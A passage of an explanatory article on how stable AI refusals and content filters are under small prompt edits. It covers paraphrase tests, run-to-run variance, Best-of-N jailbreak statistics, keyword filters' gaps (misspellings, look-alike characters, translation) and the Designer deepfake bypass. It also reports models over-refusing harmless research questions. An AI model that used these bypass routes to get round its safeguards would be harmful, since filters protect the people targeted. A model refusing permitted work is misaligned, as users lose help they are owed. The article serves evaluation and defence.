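In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) ran a larger test using paraphrases instead of single words. They took 2,000 prompts from existing collections, most designed to sound riskier than they are, and had five paraphrases written for each. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of the resulting prompts, GPT-3.5 6.3%, and GPT-4o-mini 3.8%.

The overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses consistently. Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold on Anonto and colleagues' measure of inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It combines differences in their embeddings, in the probabilities the model gives to each token, and in how predictable the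 whole text is to the model.

A high score shows that the model processed two similar prompts quite differently, but it doesn't measure how many groups of paraphrases received both answers and refusals. The researchers also accepted paraphrases with a similarity to the original as low as 0.60, and they kept prompts with middling scores on automatic safety checks instead of the clearly safe ones. Some pairs may therefore have been different requests, and some refusals may have been reasonable.

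### When a changed word should change the answer

Changing a single phrase in a prompt can make a harmless request dangerous. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set described the same task, but one involved a protein from the human body, one a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one a protein from a toxin or tightly controlled microbe. The researchers called the last group "dual-use" because research on it can be used for both protection and harm.

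A model that ignores this change is not robust but careless. To measure how well 19 models told the groups apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests it had become more likely to refuse harmless research.

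The researchers also changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. They tried four alternative versions on 36 of the biology prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points in models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. These three figures equal 1/15, 4/15 and 13/15 after rounding, so they may come from a small part of the sample.

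Claude's stability may come from Anthropic's service rather than the model itself. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of Claude's refusals gave the same kind of reason, which they took as a sign that the service uses standard templates. A separate filter that checks only the user's message would produce the same result whatever the system prompt said.

### What developers report about their 2026 models

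The refusal rates in developers' system cards, like OpenAI's unsafe-image rates, seldom measure how sensitive a model is to small edits. The closest thing to a test of wording is in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave its models harmless questions with long, detailed justifications. In one example, a question about the symptoms of chemical exposure followed a medical student's account of a hospital presentation.

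| Model | Harmless questions refused | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.01% | 7.15% | 4.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.50% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed justification as an attempt to make a suspicious request look legitimate, while Claude Opus 4.6 focused on the question itself. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons for longer before it answers, lowered the refusal rate in all four models and more than halved it in Sonnet 4.5. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than Dillitzer and colleagues' letter-case experiments, because these models could clearly do the task.

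When Anthropic made harmful requests less explicit, its models still responded safely to more than 99% of them, so the improvement on harmless questions did not come with a large drop in safety.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows how much the surrounding instructions matter. The two products use the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, first without a system prompt and then with the one from its claude.ai website.

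| | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a safe response | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The system prompt reduced unsafe responses from 5.33% to 0.47% but caused a few unnecessary refusals. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the responses it counted as unsafe discouraged the harmful activity but included too much practical detail.

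Anthropic's reviewers found the new model somewhat more susceptible than Claude Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. They were judging extended conversations, where a user can add context over several messages, so this finding does not show how the model reacts to a typo or an extra comma.

The 0% refusal rate also describes only the model, because Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that block some requests in its products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one set of independent tests, the earlier Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model.

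OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests. In a test of jailbreaks involving cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Jailbreak prompts often differ from ordinary requests in many ways at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a small change.

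## Did the small change cause the failure, or did chance?

The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single before-and-after pair can't show that an edit caused a failure. Researchers first have to know how much the output varies without any edits.

### Pictures from the same prompt

*Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much pictures from one prompt differ between seeds. It used a model to estimate how alike the two pictures in each pair look, then ranked that estimate among those for 10,000 other pairs in which both pictures came from the same prompt. A pair that scores 0.68 is more alike than 68% of those pairs. A prompt's W1KP score is the average over all pairs of its pictures.

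DALL·E 3 scored 0.99 for "a matte orange ball in the center against a pure white background". It scored 0.68 for the shorter prompt "orange ball against white background", because that prompt leaves open whether the orange is a colour or a fruit. Someone who added a comma to the shorter prompt and compared one picture from each version could easily mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of the comma.

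Such variation is normal. When people graded pairs of pictures made from the same user-written prompt, they judged only about 20% highly similar and about 10% not similar at all. Long prompts and concrete words such as "cowboy" tended to give more uniform pictures, while abstract words and words with several meanings, such as "saw", gave more varied ones. These correlations were modest (around 0.3 or below), but they suggest that a vague prompt should be tested with more seeds than a detailed one.

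Using the same seed for both versions of a prompt rules out the starting noise as the cause of a difference between the two pictures. If a cat smiles only after someone adds a comma, and the generator otherwise repeats itself exactly, the comma changed that picture. But this doesn't show that the comma makes smiles more likely, because over 100 seeds it might remove as many smiles as it adds. Testing that requires comparing how often smiles appear with and without the comma over many seeds.

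### Refusals that change without an edit

Whether a model refuses can also vary between runs of the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* covers four small open models and 876 harmful prompts, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed at least once.

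| Model | Temperature 0 (5 runs) | Temperature 1 (5 runs) | All temperatures (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 runs offer more chances to disagree than five. The choice of judge also matters, since a different judge produced the 32% reported earlier for Llama. Many of the changes were between refusing and partly complying, so counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average share over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%.

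Some of the variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical replies in all five runs for 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives a similar estimate of this background variation. With random sampling switched off, only 12% to 58% of replies were identical from one run to the next, depending on the model, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. If 3% of verdicts change after a prompt is edited in a test like this, the edit may therefore have had no effect.

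### The unedited control

The remedy is to run the original prompt as often as the edited ones. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how misleading it can be to run the original fewer times. When they sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests once, it refused them all. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times at temperature 0.8, a common default, and counted the requests that the model failed to refuse at least once.

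| Way of judging replies | Requests with a failure in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

Suppose someone had instead tried 100 edited versions of each request and compared the results with a single run of the original. By the language model's verdicts, the edits would seem to have raised the success rate from 0% to 50%, even if they had no effect. The 100% figure comes from a flaw in the measure, which counted incoherent replies as successes if they contained no refusal phrase. Llama 2 is an old, small model, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

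Heverin checked only once that a model refused the original prompt, which is also a weak control. A model that complies with a prompt in one run out of six would still refuse it in a single check 83% of the time.

A fair test therefore needs several edited variants, many runs of each, and just as many runs of the original with the same model, settings and judge. The variants also have to request the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) specifies that they should keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant. More requests, variants and runs make the average more precise, but they do not remove the effect of the chosen model, temperature or scoring method, so a report should show results for each of those separately.

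Comparing results request by request makes a test more sensitive, because models refuse some requests more often than others, whatever the wording. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with two models on the coding benchmark HumanEval. If each model attempts every task once and the analysis compares only overall scores, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models task by task lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same method works for comparing two versions of a prompt.

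### How much of the variation comes from wording?

By running each prompt variant repeatedly, researchers can separate the variation in a yes-or-no outcome into differences between variants and chance differences between runs of the same variant. Each variant's violation rate is the share of its runs that produce a violation. If all variants have the same number of runs, the mean rate is the average of these rates.

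total variance = mean rate × (1 − mean rate)

variance within variants = average of rate × (1 − rate)

variance between variants = average of (rate − mean rate)²

Total variance is the sum of the variance within prompt variants, which comes from chance because the wording stays the same, and the variance between variants, which comes from the wording.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 80% of runs with one variant of a prompt and never with the other nine. Its mean violation rate across the ten variants is 8%, the same as if it broke them in 8% of runs with every variant.

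| | One bad variant | Ten equal variants |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rates | Nine at 0%, one at 80% | Ten at 8% |
| Mean rate | 8% | 8% |
| Total variance | 0.0736 | 0.0736 |
| Variance within variants | 0.0160 | 0.0736 |
| Variance between variants | 0.0576 | 0 |
| Share due to wording | 78% | 0% |

In the left-hand column, the variance within each of the nine safe variants is zero, and the variance within the tenth is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the average over all ten is 0.016. The nine safe variants' rates are each 0.08 below the mean and the tenth's is 0.72 above it, so the average squared distance from the mean is 0.0576.

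In the situation on the left, a developer should find out what is special about the tenth wording. In the one on the right, the wording is not the cause, so rephrasing the prompt would not help.

Running each variant once isn't enough to distinguish the two situations. The chance of exactly one failure in the ten runs is 80% on the left and 38% on the right, so that result would be unsurprising in either case. With 20 runs of each variant, both situations would produce about 16 failures in total, but on the left they would all come from one variant, while on the right they would be spread across the variants.

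This limits what some published results can show. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of calculation to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of test questions. Altered wording accounted for about half of the variance in correctness in most of the open models tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But the study ran each altered question only once, so the share attributed to wording also includes the effect of chance. The paper therefore describes this share as an upper bound.

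Such a bound can be far off, as the ten equal variants show. After one run each, every variant has an observed rate of either 0% or 100%, so all the variance appears to come from wording when none of it does. Even with 20 runs each, chance differences between the observed rates would make wording appear to account for about 5% of the variance on average.

The share can also make wording look unimportant when it isn't. If the bad variant failed in 0.8% of runs instead of 80%, it would still cause every failure, but wording would account for only 0.7% of the variance. When failures are rare, nearly all the variance is chance. The share can be modest even when failures are common. Wording explains about 14% of the variance across the four company names in Aithos' insider-trading test, although the violation rates ranged from 43% to 88%. Reports therefore need to give the rate for each variant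 alongside the share.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, while chance explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% of the variance and chance explained 34%.

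### Rare failures over many attempts

Chance matters in its own right when someone can keep trying. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one failure in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one failure, and 3,000 give a 95% chance, even if the prompt is never changed.

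Treating repeated attempts as independent is only an approximation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) points out that repeated replies from one service may be correlated, which would make the usual margins of error too narrow. At temperature 0, where many replies are nearly identical, 1,000 attempts may offer far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to fail.

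The formula also applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false failure in 1,000 safe replies. So a judge that is accurate enough for single replies may be useless for finding the worst of 1,000.

Very rare failures are also hard to find before release. A test of 1,000 runs would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99.9% of the time, but a service that answers billions of prompts a day could produce thousands of such failures daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes making deliberately unsafe versions of a model, in which harmful replies are common enough to count, and using those counts to estimate how often the original model produces harmful replies.

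### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The formula above is for a single request and doesn't carry over simply to a set, because some requests are much riskier than others. Suppose 100 requests each fail in 1% of attempts. After 100 attempts at each, about 63 will have failed at least once. If instead ten of them fail in 10% of attempts and the other 90 never fail, the average rate is still 1%, but at most ten will ever fail, however many attempts are made.

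SABER, a method from Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester, takes these differences into account. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the failure rates of the requests follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging the chance of surviving N attempts over that curve gives, for large N:

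share of requests that have not failed ≈ C × N^(−α)

This formula is a power law, and C is a constant that depends on α and β. For any single request, the chance of no failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. In a mixed set, the riskiest requests fail early, so those that remain after N attempts are mostly requests with failure rates below about 1/N. Under a beta distribution, the share of requests with rates below a small number x is proportional to x^α, and setting x = 1/N gives N^(−α).

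The value of α therefore depends on how many requests have rates close to zero. When α is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the share that has not failed. When α is 0.37, it removes only about a quarter of it. (The paper says at one point that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but its formula implies the opposite.)

To make a prediction, the researchers estimate α from a small number of attempts, n, and start from the share of requests that have failed by then:

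predicted share failed after N attempts = 1 − (share not failed after n) × (n ÷ N)^α

If 40% of requests have not failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the predicted share that fail within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × √0.1, or about 87%.

Feng and colleagues checked the method on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three ways of altering prompts, two models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true result. They then used a random sample of 100 to predict the share that would fail within 1,000 attempts.

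SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate into the formula for a single request, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts too few failures because it assigns zero risk to a request with no failures in 100 attempts. A request that fails once in 500 attempts on average would usually show no failures in 100, but it would probably fail at least once in 1,000.

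One of the three ways of altering prompts was to change letters and capitalization at random, as in Best-of-N Jailbreaking. The table shows the share of requests that failed within 1,000 such attempts.

| Model | Judge | Actual | SABER | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
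| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |

SABER's average error here was 2.8 points, higher than its average across all 12 combinations. Some easy cases lower the overall average, including one in which every request failed and both methods predicted 100%. For Llama, changing the judge moved the actual result by almost ten points, far more than SABER's error, so the method can't be more reliable than the judge.

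The beta distribution is a convenient assumption, but it passed a statistical check in only nine of the 12 combinations. Where the fit was poor, unusually many requests almost never failed or almost always did. The basic model also implies that every request will fail eventually, which is false if a filter blocks some of them every time. Feng and colleagues offer a version with a fixed share of requests that never fail, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in 100,000. Their test stopped at 1,000 attempts, and they did not include the most advanced models because of the cost.

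A ranking based on single attempts can also mislead. With one attempt per request, random letter changes worked less often on GPT-4.1-mini than prompts from a specially trained model, but by 15 attempts they worked more often.

### Reporting the result

A safety test should report both the mean violation rate across all variants and the rate for the worst variant. The mean describes the risk from users who happen to word a request in one of these ways, and the worst variant's rate describes the risk from someone who deliberately tries them all.

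Both figures need a margin of error. If a variant fails in 16 of 20 runs, a standard 95% interval for its true failure rate is about 58% to 92%. The worst variant's observed rate is also probably too high, because picking the highest of several results favours those raised by chance. If ten variants all have a true failure rate of 8% and each gets 20 runs, there is about an even chance that at least one will fail four or more times, an observed rate of 20% or more. Running the apparent worst variant again and counting only the new runs corrects for this.

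Running each wording more times can't make up for testing too few wordings. If one wording in ten is dangerous, a test of three randomly chosen wordings will include no dangerous ones 73% of the time, however often it repeats them. A test needs 29 wordings to have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous wording.

The same limit applies to a test with no failures. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, so 300 runs without a failure rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. If all 300 runs used one prompt, this bound applies only to that prompt. If they used 300 wordings picked at random from a collection, it applies to the average failure rate across the collection, and a few wordings could still fail every time. If they were split into 30 runs of each of ten wordings,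 the bound for any single wording would be almost 10%.

Calculations of this kind don't cover wordings unlike those in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to predict rare failures among large numbers of users from a small test, and it has the same limit. Its forecasts assume that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, but someone searching for a wording that causes a failure has good reason to send something different.

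## Why do keyword filters miss altered prompts and block harmless ones?

A keyword filter compares characters, so an edit that a reader would hardly notice can prevent a match. Developers can loosen the comparison to allow for such edits, but each time they do, the filter also blocks more harmless text. Unlike a model, the filter always gives the same result for the same text.

### How a filter matches a word

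The simplest keyword filter blocks any prompt that contains an entry on its list. Settings determine what counts as a match. Discord's *Auto Moderation*, the documentation for the chat service's message filter, describes four options, all of which ignore letter case. A keyword can match a whole word, the start of a word, the end of a word, or any part of the text. In Discord's examples, a rule for words ending in "milk" catches "soymilk", and a rule for "press" in any position catches "espresso".

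Suppose a picture-making website for children bans the word "wine". A case-sensitive filter misses "Wine" at the start of a sentence. The developers can fix that by converting every prompt to lower case before checking it. They can then add rules for plurals, spaced-out letters and typos.

| Repair | Now caught | Now blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore letter case | Wine, WINE | Wine, a program that runs Windows software on other systems |
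| Match inside words | wines, winery | swine, twine |
| Remove spaces | w i n e | new inequality, snow in England |
| Allow one wrong letter | wime | wind, line, nine, wife |

Removing spaces can create false matches for "wine" because the end of one word runs into the start of the next, as in "sno**w in E**ngland". Allowing one wrong letter has a larger effect. The exact rule matches one four-letter string, while the looser rule matches 1 + 4 × 25 = 101. Most of those are nonsense, but at least 16 are ordinary English words. The looser rule still misses "wnie", a common kind of slip, because swapping two letters makes two positions wrong.

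The repairs block more harmless words when combined. If a filter for "wine" matches inside words and also allows one wrong letter, it blocks "winter", "window" and "drawing", because they contain "wint", "wind" and "wing". On a children's site, blocking requests for drawings is a bigger problem than letting through an occasional glass of wine.

Whether a filter can catch misspellings without blocking harmless words depends heavily on the length of the banned word. Allowing one wrong letter in "champagne" covers 226 strings, including the correct spelling, but hardly any of the others are words, so the filter would block almost no harmless words by mistake.

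Developers can also list exceptions. Discord lets moderators exempt up to 100 words or phrases from a custom rule, so they could keep the ban on "wine" and allow "swine". Exceptions work only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

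Stream, a company that sells moderation software, lets customers choose separately whether to match keywords inside other words and whether to treat look-alike letters as the same. Both settings are off by default.

### Characters that look the same

Computers store each character as a number defined by the Unicode standard. Some characters have more than one valid form. A "ç" can be a single character, or a "c" followed by a separate cedilla. The two look identical on a screen, but a filter that compares the numbers finds no match.

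Normalisation removes such differences. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD. For all four, a program splits combined characters into their parts and puts any accents in a fixed order. For NFC and NFKC, it then recombines the parts where it can. Equivalent strings end up with the same numbers.

The forms with a K also merge characters that look different but stand for the same letter or digit, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

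| Two versions of a text | Same after NFC or NFD? | Same after NFKC or NFKD? |
|---|---|---|
| "ç" as one character, or as "c" plus a cedilla | Yes | Yes |
| "fi" as one joined character, or as two letters | No | Yes |
| Full-width letters, or ordinary ones | No | Yes |
| "Wine", or "wine" | No | No |
| "wime", or "wine" | No | No |
| "w i n e", or "wine" | No | No |
| Cyrillic "с", or Latin "c" | No | No |

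None of the four normalisation forms changes plain ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation). Developers therefore need separate repairs for capitals, typos and added spaces in ordinary English prompts.

It doesn't remove accents either. A filter can delete them as an extra step, but that turns the Polish "winę", a form of the word for guilt, into "wine".

The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply the K forms blindly to arbitrary text, because they can erase distinctions that carry meaning. For example, they remove the superscript from 2⁵, turning it into 25. The Consortium compares these forms to converting text to upper or lower case, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. A filter can avoid most of the harm by checking a normalised copy of the prompt and passing the original to the generator.

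Letters from different alphabets remain distinct after normalisation, even when nobody could tell them apart by eye. Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) deals with these separately. Its example is the word "scope" in Latin letters and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic ones. To compare two such strings, a program reduces each to a "skeleton":

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
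3. Replace each remaining character with a standard look-alike from a published table.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical, though text that runs from right to left needs some reordering first. According to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the table covers about 6,565 characters, and it and NFKC replace 31 characters differently. A filter that uses both can therefore give different results depending on which it applies first.

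This repair also produces false positives. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English "cop". According to the standard, its test may be "overly inclusive" in some cases, and simply checking whether a string could pass for one in another alphabet is likely to flag many legitimate strings.

The Unicode Consortium designed these checks for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses. A service can require usernames to use a limited set of characters, but it can't reasonably do that for prompts, which may be in any language or mix several.

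### The list has words, but the harm is in the request

Even a filter that recognised every spelling of "wine" would miss many requests for a picture of it. A child could paraphrase the word as "a glass of fermented grape juice", translate it into Dutch as "wijn", or only imply wine by asking for "grown-ups raising a toast at a vineyard".

Longer keyword lists help only to a limited extent. Adding "grape juice" would catch the paraphrase but also block many harmless requests, such as those for pictures of breakfast. The vineyard request contains no obvious word to add, since each of its words is harmless by itself.

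Translated prompts seem easier to catch because developers can write a list for each language, but they don't always do so. When Discord introduced its filter in 2022, the ready-made lists were only in English, and TechSpot reported that communities using other languages had to write their own. A banned word in one language can also be a harmless word in another. "Gift" is German for "poison", so a filter that applied a German entry for it to every prompt would block English prompts about birthday gifts.

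The "visual synonyms" that OpenAI found in DALL·E 3 exposed the same limit.

### English and Dutch prompts in two older generators

In *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pladet (2024) compared how often the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 3 blocked the same kinds of request in English and Dutch. Both generators are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Pladet used chatbots to write 500 short sexual prompts and 500 violent ones in English, then had ChatGPT translate them into Dutch.

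| Generator | Type of prompt | Blocked in English | Blocked in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual | 57.6% | 11.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Violent | 0% | 0% |
| DALL·E 3 | Sexual | about 94% | about 94% |
| DALL·E 3 | Violent | about 45% | about 67% |

The drop from 57.6% to 11.4% looks like a word list that nobody had translated, but it probably isn't. Pladet's literature review explains that Stable Diffusion's filter examines the finished picture. It compares CLIP's encoding of the picture with 17 stored concepts and withholds the picture if it comes too close to any of them. (Another chapter of the thesis calls the filter text-based, which doesn't fit that description.)

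A likelier explanation is that the generator often failed to interpret the Dutch prompts and produced harmless pictures, so the filter had nothing to block. Pladet's grading of the pictures that got through supports this. The 500 English prompts led to 50 pictures with at least some nudity or sexual content, while the 500 Dutch prompts led to only 11, even though the filter blocked far fewer of them.

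DALL·E 3's results don't fit the idea of an untranslated list either. It blocked sexual prompts equally often in English and Dutch, and violent prompts more often in Dutch. OpenAI's system translated Dutch prompts into English and rewrote them before generating a picture, so an English-only check would have been less of a weakness if it ran after the translation. The thesis doesn't establish whether it did, or why violent prompts were blocked more often in Dutch.

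Translation did clearly affect one text check. Pladet ran the prompts for DALL·E 3 through Perspective API, a service that scores text for threats and sexual content. The median score for violent prompts was 0.19 in English but 0.04 in Dutch. After DALL·E 3 rewrote the Dutch prompts in English, their median rose to 0.14, even though the rewriting was supposed to make prompts safer. Pladet suggests that Perspective may have trouble with Dutch, which would mean that its low scores understated how violent the original prompts were.

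The study therefore gives little direct evidence about keyword filters. Testing one would require a known word list and a check that the generator understood both languages equally well. But Stable Diffusion's filter, like any word list, blocks only what its developers chose to include. The zeros for violence illustrate this limit, since more than a third of the pictures from violent English prompts showed at least implied violence.

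### Microsoft Designer in January 2024

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on the social network X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel. People there were making such pictures of celebrities with Designer, a free Microsoft image generator that ran on DALL·E 3.

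According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*, 404 Media found that Designer's safeguards missed slightly misspelled names and descriptions that contained no sexual terms but led to sexual pictures. Neither method worked after Microsoft made changes.

In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, Microsoft said its filters for explicit content had been running and it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing them. It said it couldn't reproduce the images on X but had strengthened its text filtering as a precaution. According to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, Microsoft also couldn't confirm that the images came from Designer.

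Microsoft's statement and 404 Media's findings could both be true. A filter can work as designed and leave no record of a problem if a prompt contains nothing that the filter looks for. This is only a possible explanation, because Microsoft didn't say whether its text filter was a word list, a classifier or both.

Looser matching can catch a misspelled name, at the risk of blocking prompts about people with similar names. But no change to how the filter compares letters will catch a sexual description that contains no sexual terms, because the filter would have to recognize what the description means.

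Closing known gaps also does little to discourage people who enjoy looking for new ones. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to a kind of game on 4chan in which users competed to get past the safeguards of several image generators. Similarly, Mindgard found in 2026 that further changes to its ChatGPT prompt still worked after OpenAI had responded.

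X responded much more bluntly by blocking all searches for Swift's name for a few days, which SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) likened to a sledgehammer. Fans looking for concert news also got an error message.

In March 2024, a Microsoft employee, Shane Jones, complained publicly about violent and sexual pictures from the company's Copilot image tool. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that the tool then began to block the phrases "pro choice" and "pro life". The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) also lists "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Blocking these phrases could also stop harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a peaceful rally or of a clock at twenty past four. Microsoft acknowledged in Copilot's message that "even safe content can be blocked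 by mistake".

Even under the new rules, the tool could still produce images of gory car crashes. Copilot refused when the Windows Central reporter typed just "automobile accident", but it made several pictures when he phrased the request as a full question. He doesn't say whether he repeated either version, so chance may explain the difference.

### What keyword filters still do well

Despite these faults, keyword filters need very little computing power. A program can check a prompt against thousands of entries in a single pass through the text, without a model or a graphics chip, and finish before the generator starts.

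A keyword filter is also predictable, and it blocks every prompt that contains a listed word, however many harmless details surround it. By contrast, when Pladet added innocent details to sexual prompts that Stable Diffusion had blocked, a quarter of the English prompts and 63% of the Dutch ones got through, although about nine in ten of the resulting pictures were harmless.

When a keyword filter makes a mistake, the cause is easy to find. Discourse's guide to watched words, written for administrators of its forum software, describes a page where they can display the list, search it and delete entries. If a child complains that the site won't draw swine, someone can find the rule responsible within minutes and correct it without affecting the others, whereas a classifier has no single entry to delete.

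Outsiders may not get to see the list, though. TechSpot reported that Discord kept its ready-made lists private so that users couldn't work around them. This secrecy also prevents users from checking whether the lists are fair.

These strengths matter most when the target is a long, distinctive string with few harmless uses, such as the full name of a person who has asked a service not to make pictures of them. Unlike "wine", such a name rarely occurs inside other words, and few ordinary words are one letter away from it.

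## Why do trained classifiers miss altered prompts?

A trained classifier can catch requests that a word list can't, because it scores the whole prompt instead of matching particular strings. A request for grown-ups raising a toast at a vineyard contains no banned word, but a classifier trained on enough examples could connect it with wine. However, the classifier calculates its score from the prompt's exact tokens, so an edit that no reader would notice can change the score.

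### From prompt to score

A classifier processes a prompt in layers, much as a text model does, and then computes a single number, u, for the whole prompt. In a typical design, it multiplies each entry in a final vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. A standard formula converts u into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−u))

The filter blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold the developers chose. In the documentation for one such classifier, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a blunt attempt to override a model's instructions scores 1.000.

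Suppose the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to u = 0, and a typo lowers u by 0.4. For a plainly harmful prompt with a u of 4, the classifier's output drops from 0.98 to 0.97, and the prompt stays blocked. For a borderline prompt with a u of 0.2, it drops from 0.55 to 0.45, and the prompt gets through. A slight shift therefore mainly affects prompts already near the threshold.

People choose the threshold partly out of habit. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the usual choice is 0.5. But two of the three models it examined, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, balanced misses and false positives best at about 0.1. Many harmful texts must therefore have scored between 0.1 and 0.5, so the usual threshold would miss them even if nobody had edited them.

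### Close to the threshold and far from it

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested how often a paraphrase changes the verdict of six open guard models, classifiers that check text for safety. They used a chatbot's replies instead of users' prompts, but the guard models score both the same way. A small language model paraphrased each reply and discarded the versions it judged to have a different meaning.

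In this test, a high score means safe, and the threshold is 0.5. The table groups replies by their original score and shows the share in each group for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | In between | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
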